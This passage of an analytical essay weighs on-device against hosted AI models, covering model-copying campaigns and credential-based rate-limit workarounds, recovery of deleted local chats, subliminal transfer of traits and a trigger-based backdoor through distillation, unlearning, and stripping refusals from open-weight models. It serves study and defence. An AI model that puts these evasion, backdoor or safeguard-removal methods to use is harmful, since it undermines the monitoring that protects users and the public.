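In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which one busy customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them. A host can detect a campaign like this only by recognising that thousands of apparently separate customers are working together.

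PCC's privacy protections make that harder, because Apple can't read the requests or tell which ones came from the same person. Apple relies more on limiting how many requests each device can make. Dittmar and colleagues found that one long-lived credential allowed about 1,000 requests a day. At that rate, 16 million requests would take 160 days with 100 credentials. The researchers got six credentials from a single device before Apple stopped issuing them, so 17 devices might be enough to get the initial 100.

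They also ran into a second limit, which could disable a credential for one to two months after as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day. That would probably slow a copying campaign far more than the daily limit would. But the researchers collected enough credentials from the devices in their laboratory to run thousands of test questions, and a company determined to copy the model could afford many more devices.

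A model copied through queries may do badly on tasks the prompts didn't cover. Collecting millions of answers also takes time, so the host can tighten its limits or close accounts before the copying is finished.

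## Weighing user privacy against oversight of use

A developer that can't read its users' requests can't leak them, but it also can't notice when somebody uses the model to run a fraud. Apple accepted this trade when it designed Private Cloud Compute, and a developer that ships an on-device model usually gives up even more oversight. Whether this is a good trade depends on what can happen to stored requests and how much misuse a company can stop by reading them.

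### The case for keeping requests on the device

If a request never leaves the phone, nobody can steal it from the developer's servers or obtain it from the developer with a subpoena. The developer can't sell it or train a model on it either, even if the company later changes its privacy policy or gets a new owner. People who use a hosted service have to trust the operator's privacy promises, and a court can force the operator to break them.

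OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025 a federal court ordered it to stop erasing them. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training models on its articles without payment, and Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the Times wanted to search the logs for evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered chats from free accounts and several kinds of paid account, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed the order.

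OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) describes this as an agreement between OpenAI and the news outlets, under which OpenAI had to keep saving outputs from certain accounts. OpenAI also kept some of the data it had saved between April and September, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat that an American deleted in June might therefore still have been on OpenAI's servers in October.

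In November the judge separately ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). The publishers have since alleged that OpenAI had already built its own database of about 78 million anonymised conversations to check for copyright infringement (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). The lawsuit was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

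The preservation order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI did not store their requests. A hosted service can therefore avoid this danger without moving the model to the device. But its customers have to trust that the operator stores nothing, whereas the owner of a phone can switch off the network and see that the model still works.

That test doesn't rule out an app that saves requests and sends them later. Android's designers tried to prevent this for Gemini Nano, which runs inside a system service called AICore. Zhang and Couque (2024) write in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* that AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of a request after answering it. An app that uses AICore still has its own copy of what the user typed, so the user must also trust the app.

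### Recovering deleted chats from a phone

Deleting a local chat doesn't always erase it. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues) describes ORISA, a tool they built to recover deleted conversations from Android apps with local language models. While such an app is running, it keeps the conversation's tokens in working memory, along with the model's intermediate results for those tokens (the key-value cache), so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. When the user deletes the chat, the app stops using this memory but doesn't overwrite it.

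The researchers tested 60 combinations of apps, models and settings across ten apps. ORISA recovered every token that the model could still use when the chat ended, plus an average of about 33 percent more from earlier text that no longer fitted within the model's limit. It then loads the recovered cache into a working copy of the model, which an investigator can question about the conversation. In October, *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a test in which the researchers told an assistant 100 invented facts and deleted the chat. The original session could by then recall only 14 of the facts, but the restored one recalled 26.

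An investigator can recover deleted chats from memory only with physical access to the phone while the app is still running, so restarting the phone should usually prevent recovery. App developers could also prevent it by overwriting the memory when a user deletes a chat. Until they do, they shouldn't tell users that deletion is immediate and complete.

The exposure is still much smaller than with hosted logs. Someone who seizes a phone may get one person's recent conversation, whereas the order against OpenAI applied to most of its consumer users. Investigators have good reasons to want such evidence. ABC 17 News reports that queries to AI platforms have helped show suspects' state of mind in several significant criminal cases.

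### The case for a host that can read requests

A company that hosts a model and keeps logs can connect requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Anthropic traced 16 accounts to two linked units that it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times utility that collected the identities of social media users.

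Claude refused explicit requests from these units to profile people, but it helped with many of the programming tasks. Anthropic found the pattern by looking across the accounts and banned all 16. If the model had run on-device, the requests would have stayed on separate computers.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33 percent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that period and 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the analysis included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so these figures don't measure how common misuse is. Without logs, though, Anthropic could not have seen a change like this.

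A host can also respond to what it finds for all users at once, without waiting for devices to update. After discovering several weapons projects, Anthropic introduced new filters for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. Withdrawing a model is just as quick but may achieve less. A researcher who had been planning risky bird flu experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired the older model.

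Bans often fail to keep people out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operators returned within days, and within weeks they were using new subscriptions under new identities. They also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work, so one host may see only part of an operation.

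A ban can also come too late. One subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the subscriber from using Claude for further design work but did not affect the finished system.

Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can't count the ones it missed, but its account is still good evidence that reading logs catches some serious misuse. It is much weaker evidence that putting a phone-sized model on a server would prevent comparable harm, because the people in these cases used far more capable models.

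### Privacy and weight security can go together

The table treats privacy and security as separate questions, although the choice is often described as privacy on the device or security on a server. It also includes private hosting, with Apple's system as the example.

| | Ordinary hosting | Private Cloud Compute | On-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read requests | The operator, and anyone who obtains its logs | By design, nobody except the user | The user, the app, and anyone who gets into the device |
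| Who holds the weights | The developer and any hosting company it uses | Apple, with Google hosting one of the models | The developer and every device owner |
| Who can spot misuse | The operator, from requests and account history | Apple, mostly from the number of requests | Nobody remotely, unless the app reports it |
| Who can withdraw the model | The developer, for everyone | Apple, for everyone | The developer, but only for copies it still manages |

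Apple's Private Cloud Compute gives users most of the privacy of a local model while keeping the weights in data centres. A developer using this approach can protect both its users' requests and its weights, as long as the feature can depend on a network, but it gives up most of its ability to monitor use.

Private hosting allows some control over individual requests. A developer could run a filter on the protected server, where users couldn't remove it, to refuse dangerous requests without showing them to any employee. But a server that deletes each request after answering it can't compare new requests with earlier ones or with those from other accounts.

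Some people use such services to avoid scrutiny. The platform for virologists sent its customers' requests through a zero-data-retention service to hide their content. Anthropic began its investigation when its filter blocked a request that would normally have gone through that platform. After the bans, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no data.

A developer can make this choice separately for each feature. Summarising medical letters is a good candidate for private hosting, since the letters are sensitive and a summary is unlikely to help anyone commit a serious crime. The case for keeping logs, at least for a limited time, is stronger for an agent that writes and runs code for hours. Putting the most capable model on private servers removes oversight where it is probably most useful.

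### What the compromises fail to catch

Gemini Nano already has safety filters that run on the device, so no one else needs to see the conversation. According to Zhang and Couque, Android checks both the prompt and the answer before the app receives anything, and the model is also trained to refuse harmful requests. Chrome stores small text-safety models next to Gemini Nano for a similar purpose. These filters protect ordinary users from harmful answers they didn't want and stop people who would give up after one refusal.

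Filters on the device can't stop someone who runs a copied model without them. They also check too little text at a time to catch a project that someone has divided into innocent-looking parts. Even hosted safeguards have trouble with this. They refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user developing malware, but the user did better after dividing the work into smaller tasks and spreading them over later sessions. That approach should work at least as well on a device that has no record of earlier requests and no account to ban.

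A developer could also collect totals from many devices without learning what any one of them did. One way to do this is randomised response, a technique from surveys about embarrassing subjects. Suppose each phone notes whether its filter blocked anything that day, then tosses a virtual coin. If the coin lands heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports yes or no at random. A single yes then proves very little about its owner. If the filter really blocked something on a fraction *t* of phones, the fraction *y* that report yes will be about

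y = t/2 + 1/4

and the developer can estimate *t* as 2*y* − 1/2.

With a million phones, the random answers typically throw this estimate off by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly 900 phones. That is accurate enough to detect that a new version of the model triggers the filter on 2 percent of phones instead of 1 percent, which may mean the update has a fault. But a group the size of the 16 Iranian accounts would be too small to detect. Other methods can give the developer an exact total while hiding the individual reports, but a group that small would still be indistinguishable from ordinary false alarms. Even if the total rose sharply, the developer could not read the requests or tell which phones caused the rise.

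The remaining compromise is to host only models above some capability threshold and let weaker ones run on devices. This keeps oversight of the models that can do the most harm, and Anthropic has some evidence that it helps. Anthropic's filters blocked the bird flu research on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with models from its weakest class instead. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

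The threshold misses harm that doesn't require a strong model. Mali's platform uses local models to write intelligence dossiers on the owners of phone numbers. In another of Anthropic's cases, freelance developers in Russia were designing a swarm of attack drones, each with a small language model on board to control when it attacked, observed or returned to base. They used Claude to build the software, but the drones wouldn't need Claude to fly. A host might catch such a project during development, but once the system runs on its own hardware, neither the host nor the small model's developer can switch it off.

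A threshold also needs regular review, because models small enough for a phone keep improving. Even so, it seems the best of these compromises for consumer products. A local model that only rewrites emails and blocks scams gives most people a real gain in privacy and hides relatively little serious misuse from the developer. The filters and totals also help find faults, but a developer shouldn't describe them as a replacement for the monitoring a host can do.

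### Consent to the download

A developer still needs the user's permission to store a large model on their device, even if running it there keeps requests private. This was Alexander Hanff's main complaint in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, the May 2026 That Privacy Guy post that started the dispute over Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano. Hanff had created a new Chrome profile for automated website tests, and Chrome installed the model even though no person ever typed or clicked anything in that profile. The Mac's record of file changes shows that the installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Hanff also cites reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the file again after they deleted it.

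A website's code can apparently start the download too. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* quotes Google's explanation that merely checking whether the model is available sometimes triggers the download if the user profile is new and Chrome's scam detection is using Gemini Nano.

Hanff argues that this breaks Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. The rule covers the storage itself, so processing requests locally is no defence. Hanff's argument is at least plausible, because Chrome works without the file and nobody had requested anything in the test profile, though Google could argue that scam detection is part of the service people expect from a browser. Hanff calls on regulators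 to enforce the law but doesn't mention a formal complaint in the post.

Hanff also objects that Chrome's design could mislead users about which features run locally. The prominent "AI Mode" button in the address bar sends questions to Google's servers, but people who know about the local model might assume the button uses it. The features that do use the local model, such as help with writing, are in less visible menus. A developer that offers both local and hosted features should label them clearly, or users may type something into a hosted service that they would have shared only with a local one.

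Google replied on 6 May in a statement to Android Authority (*Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026), saying that Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024, that the model supports scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when the device is short of resources. In February, Google had also begun rolling out a setting that deletes the model and stops further downloads. Shah reports that Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, defended on-device AI as vital to the browser's security (*Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash*, 2026).

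The control, a switch called "On-device AI" in Chrome's system settings, was therefore not a response to Hanff. An early version had already appeared in Chrome's experimental edition, as ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection* described. But the rollout was slow. Android Authority's reporter couldn't find the switch on a Mac in May, and heise online couldn't find it either. Turning the switch off may disable features that depend on the model.

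Google later changed the text beside the switch. That Privacy Guy reports that an earlier version said the models ran without sending users' data to Google's servers, and that the new version leaves this out. The edit removes a promise that some users may have relied on when they left the feature on, though it doesn't prove that Chrome now sends the data anywhere.

The switch stops repeated downloads for people who know about it, but an opt-out isn't the same as asking first. For a writing assistant, a developer can easily ask when someone first tries the feature, state the download size and offer a hosted version in the meantime. Asking is harder for scam detection, which should be ready before the user reaches the first dangerous page. Chrome could still explain this when people install the browser and let them decline. If a user deletes the model later, the developer should not download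 it again.

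## Checking what a distilled model reveals about its teacher

If a developer distills a small model (the student) from a larger one (the teacher), shipping the student may also reveal something about the teacher, even if the teacher never leaves the developer's servers. Anyone who extracts the student gets an imitation of the teacher, made by people with much better access to the teacher than a customer would have. Before shipping it, the developer needs to know how much the student has learned from the teacher.

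### How a student learns from its teacher

To write text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks a token based on those probabilities. In the most thorough kind of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The developer runs the same text through both models, compares their probabilities at each position and adjusts the student's weights slightly so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. The developer repeats this over a huge amount of text, and the teacher's weights never change.

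The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *T(v)* and the student gives it *S(v)*, the loss at one position is

Σ *T(v)* × ln(*T(v)* / *S(v)*)

added up over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next:

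| Next token | Teacher | Student at first | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At first the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.21. After some training it is about 0.03. The student is learning both the right answer and how often the teacher would make each mistake.

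A simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's written answers. The training data then contains only the tokens the teacher picked, and training makes those tokens more likely. Learning the 70-20-10 split this way would take many samples, but the developer needs only text. This is also why outsiders can copy a hosted model by querying it. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the developer can include that too, so that the student is trained on the steps as well as the answer.

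Either the teacher or the student can write the training text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes off-policy distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's responses, from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher supplies the probabilities at each position. On-policy training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. It often uses the same loss with *T* and *S* swapped, which penalises the student heavily for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

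### Gemini as a teacher for Apple's models

In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Apple's deal with Google lets Apple distil Gemini, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* quotes the report as saying that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce models small enough for its devices. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* describes Gemini's answers and reasoning as the training data for these smaller models. Full access would presumably let Apple train on Gemini's probabilities too, and 9to5Mac says a student model could learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* reports that Apple can also edit Gemini itself.

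Apple has confirmed much less. In June it described its new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and listed synthetic data among its training materials, but it mentioned neither Gemini nor distillation. Google confirmed in April that Gemini would power a new version of Siri, but that doesn't show how Apple trained the models on its phones. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the whole family as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. MacStories writes that the cloud models are not Gemini but were refined by Apple with data from Google's most advanced models. Distillation therefore probably played some part, though it is unclear which Gemini model was the teacher and what the training data covered.

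If these reports are right, Google's hosted model helped train a model that is now on Apple customers' phones, where Google can't update it or decide how to protect it. A developer that lets another company distil its model takes on some of the extraction risk of every student model that company ships. The developer should agree with that company in advance which abilities the students may have and who will test for abilities they shouldn't have. Google's added exposure is probably small, because it already publishes Gemma and ships Gemini Nano, so anyone who wants to study a small Google model can use those.

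### What the student's size rules out

Nobody could reconstruct a teacher's weights from an extracted student, because the student is too small to contain them. For example, a teacher with 1.2 trillion weights at 8 bits would fill 1.2 terabytes, 1,600 times as much as a 0.75-gigabyte student with 3 billion weights at 2 bits. Even a student with 20 billion weights at 2 bits would be only 1/240 the size of that teacher.

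But this doesn't show which of the teacher's abilities are missing. A 100-page manual takes up about 200 kilobytes as plain text, less than 0.03 percent of the smaller student's file, so dangerous knowledge could easily fit. A student also learns best the abilities its training data exercised most, so it may be nearly as good as the teacher at one narrow task and useless at another. The developer has to measure which abilities the student has.

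### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model trained on a teacher's chemistry answers will learn some chemistry. It can also pick up the teacher's traits from data unrelated to them, as Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student on the numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction, but it often names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

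The effect can be very large. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with politicians, using 10,000 lists of numbers for each. A Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers when trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, and in about 78 percent when the teacher had been instructed to love Trump. Looking at the data wouldn't have helped much, since a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

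A developer can live with a model that likes pandas. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether skills and harmful habits pass over in the same way. In each case the student started from the same model as the teacher and trained on data that seemed unrelated:

| What the teacher had learned | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
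| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French when the prompt has a woman's name | 90,000 lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a man's name or none |
| Cheating at computer chess | 100,000 lists of numbers | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French example is a simple backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it. A completely new skill transferred to the student less well. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its predictions explained 92 percent of the variation in those outputs. The student's predictions explained 38 percent when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, and none when it learned only from written text.

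All these students started with the same weights as their teachers, which seems to matter a great deal. Dubiński and colleagues also used the letter-counting teacher to train another company's model, which scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for a control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

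Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models. With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs. Transfer between different models was usually much weaker in their experiments with numbers. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order. The smallest student also picked up little from larger teachers in the same family, which is the relevant case for a phone model distilled from a larger one. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise found much weaker transfer between different models.

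Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small LoRA add-on. The effect also depended on the standard instructions the student saw in training. Removing them cut one student's preference for wolves from 50 to 13 percent, close to the original model's 9 percent. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

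A 3-billion-parameter student can't start as a copy of a trillion-parameter teacher, so hidden transfer is probably a minor problem when a developer distils a very large model for a phone. I worry about it more when a developer uses one version of a small model to write training data for the next, because both versions may start from the same weights.

Filtering the training text may not remove a trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which traits transferred even after faithful paraphrasing. Text filters also leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged. In the on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues screened the text for the target animal, but the teacher still gave animal names some probability at each position. Leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer. A developer that distils from probabilities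 should therefore filter them as well as the text.

### Abilities that distillation leaves behind

Distillation can also help remove an ability. Developers sometimes use unlearning, which is further training that makes a model fail at something dangerous. The ability usually returns after a little fine-tuning, which anyone with an extracted copy can do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student distilled from an unlearned teacher regains the ability as easily.

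In one experiment, researchers trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly. It appeared to know no Korean, but it relearned the language quickly when they fine-tuned it on Korean text. A second student, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two students behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so ordinary questions would not have revealed that the first still had most of its ability in Korean.

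A developer won't normally have a model that never learned the dangerous material. The researchers therefore used standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into students that started with random weights. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, and some resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained only on filtered data. Distillation was less effective when the unlearning had worked poorly. The method requires labels for less than 0.01 percent of the original training data, because the student learns from the teacher's predictions and the teacher no longer predicts Korean well.

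Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. They replaced each weight *w* with

(1 − *a*) × *w* + *a* × *b* × noise

where *a* sets how much of the original weight to discard and *b* sets the strength of the noise. With *a* = 0.6, for example, 40 percent of each original weight remains. More damage made the lost ability harder to relearn but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

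The results were less impressive for Gemma 2 2B, a model closer to what a company might ship. The method slowed the relearning of biology and cybersecurity knowledge related to weapons, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 4.88 percent. Other methods balanced the two about as well. The researchers suspect they didn't distil for long enough, since they used only 0.015 percent as much data as the model's original training did.

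The student's starting weights may explain why these results differ so much from those on hidden traits. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model already has many of the same abilities in latent form, and a small update toward the teacher may bring them out. A student that starts with random weights has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs. A developer that makes its small model by cutting down a larger one should assume that more of the larger model's abilities have survived than the distillation data would suggest.

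Some safety training can also pass from teacher to student. Shang and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher whose developers had filtered or rewritten harmful text in its training data from the start. They distilled it into an ordinary model of the same size, then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics. The success rate of attacks rose by 5 percentage points for the student, compared with 11.6 points for a model that had received only standard safety training. This helps protect against accidental damage, but fine-tuning on school mathematics is a much milder test than an attacker deliberately training the model to comply.

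### What attackers can learn from an extracted student

Style is probably the easiest thing for an attacker to recognise. A student trained on a teacher's answers and reasoning is likely to pick up its phrasing and the order in which it works. These habits can be very distinctive. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a classifier using only word counts perfectly separated a modified teacher's task plans from the original model's, even after filtering. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original. An attacker might use such differences to work out which model taught the student. That could embarrass a company that wanted to keep its supplier secret, but it wouldn't usually be dangerous.

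The student's refusals are more useful to an attacker. If the student learned them from the teacher, an attacker can use it to find out roughly which requests the teacher refuses, without sending any to the host. The student's weights don't include the host's filters, but if the developer trained it on answers that those filters had already screened, gaps in what the student can do may hint at what the filters block.

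The most serious concern is that the student and teacher may share weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers could use downloadable models to find weaknesses in similar hosted ones. This danger is plausibly greater for a student, because its training made its outputs more like the teacher's.

Before release, the developer can measure how much the student would help someone attack the teacher. Its testers can develop attacks on the student and try them on the teacher, then do the same with attacks developed on an unrelated open-weight model of similar size. If 30 of 100 attacks developed on the student work on the teacher, but only 10 of 100 from the unrelated model do, the student gives attackers a real advantage. The developer can then fix those weaknesses in the teacher or train the student on different data.

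A student's weights may also contain evidence of traits that its teacher never shows openly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying these traits from the changes distillation made to the student's weights. The method is meant for defenders, who can use it to check a student before shipping. An outsider would need the student's starting weights as well as the extracted file, so the method is easier for outsiders to use if the developer started from a public model.

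### Why a small model doesn't stay weak

Even if this year's phone-sized model is too weak to do much harm, the next one may not be, so a developer still has reason to run these checks.

The closest estimate for phones is in *Pocket Power*, by the investor Tunguz (2026). Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o after about 23 months. The comparison uses one coding benchmark, so it is a rough guide at best. At that pace, a phone model released in December 2026 would match a leading hosted model from January 2025, and phones would reach the level of today's hosted models in late 2028. If very small models lag by six months to a year, as Hassabis estimates, phones would reach that level in 2027.

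Larger consumer machines are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of a 6 to 12 month lag was for models that run on a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. I know of no newer estimate for that kind of hardware, but in May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Many of these open-weight models are too large for a gaming card. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, also warn that the true gap is probably larger, because leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

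*How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. A small model may therefore match an old frontier model on a public benchmark well before it is as useful in practice.

"Consumer hardware" also covers a wide range of machines. *OpenJarvis* (2026) ran models of around 9 billion parameters on a $599 graphics card and a $999 Mac Mini, and models of up to about 120 billion parameters on computers costing $1,999 to $8,900. Better models have also made a large difference on the same hardware. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on one index of ability in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026.

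Distillation probably contributes to this progress, because a better teacher can improve a student without making its file larger. A rule that treats every model below, say, 4 billion parameters as safe will therefore become less reliable each year. The developer should repeat its tests whenever it changes the teacher or the training data, even if the student stays the same size.

### What to leave out of the student's training data

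The developer can start from the features the student has to support. For a model that rewrites emails and summarises messages, it can write prompts for those tasks, collect the teacher's answers and add other material only when a feature needs it. This is safer than giving the student a bit of everything the teacher can do and trying to filter out the dangers, because the filter will miss some of them. For most consumer products, I would leave out:

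- detailed help with biological, chemical or other weapons, and with breaking into computer systems;
- long tasks in which the model plans and uses tools by itself, unless a local feature depends on them;
- the teacher's private instructions, and its explanations of where it draws the line on harmful requests;
- reasoning that the feature doesn't need, since it may reveal more about the teacher than the answer does;
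- confidential documents and customers' data.

Leaving out the teacher's reasoning may make the student worse at difficult problems, but a hybrid product usually sends those to a server anyway. The student should still learn to refuse harmful requests. The developer can teach this with short refusals written for the product, which reveal less about the teacher than the teacher's own refusals would.

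Clean distillation data won't help if the student has already learned the dangerous material elsewhere. Most small models are trained on a lot of web text before distillation, so the developer has to filter that text too. A developer that controls the teacher can also copy it, use unlearning to remove the dangerous abilities from the copy, and distil from that, preferably into a student with fresh weights. If reports about its deal are right, Apple can edit Gemini and so could do this. A company that receives only the teacher's written answers has to rely on choosing its prompts and filtering the answers.

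The developer then has to check that the abilities are really missing. *Position* (2026) argues that failing the questions used for unlearning is not enough to show this, and recommends testing the model on new tasks that need the same ability and comparing it with a model trained without the unwanted data. If training that second model at full size is too expensive, the developer could compare a smaller pair. The developer should also fine-tune both models on the missing ability, as part of the broader tests for dangerous abilities. If the student learns in 50 steps what takes the comparison model 500, the ability was still there, and an attacker could bring it back just as quickly.

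## Testing the model as if its weights were published

Product testing usually covers what people can do with the finished app. Someone who extracts the weights can also run the model without the app's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer therefore has to test the weights as well as the product, and let its testers do whatever an attacker could.

### How easily people remove safeguards

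In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested open-weight models that no longer had their original safeguards. The newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details, as well as stories describing child sexual abuse.

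The maker of one removal tool told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed Gemma 4's refusals within 90 minutes of its release. Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, so its trained refusals might not last much longer once someone extracted it.

The article shows that the altered models would answer, but doesn't report whether the answers were accurate or more useful than a web search. Google replied that removing refusals is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models before launch. If anyone can remove the refusals, those evaluations have to measure what the models can do without them.

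*Guardrails Under Test* reports a larger experiment by Tech Against Terrorism, which asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. The article also cites research in which less than $200 of retraining on one graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1 percent, and retraining a model small enough to run on a phone should cost less.

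### A procedure for testing the weights

A developer can test a model in this order:

1. List the harms in scope.
2. Test the product as it will ship.
3. Remove the model's refusals and test it again.
4. Retrain it towards harm with a realistic attacker's budget.
5. Compare the results with the best open-weight models.
6. Decide, using limits written down before the tests.
7. Set a date to repeat them.

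The harms to test for depend on what the model does. Biological weapons and hacking get the most attention, but much weaker models can also do serious damage. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. A developer planning to ship an image generator should put this harm at the top of its list, and take legal advice before testing, since making such images is generally a crime. For a text model that writes fluently, fraud is a more likely problem than weapons.

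Tests of the finished product show what casual users will get. Testers should vary the reason they give for a request, because Tech Against Terrorism found that compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the same requests came with a research purpose instead of an openly harmful one. They should also read whole answers, since in 15 percent of the responses the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content.

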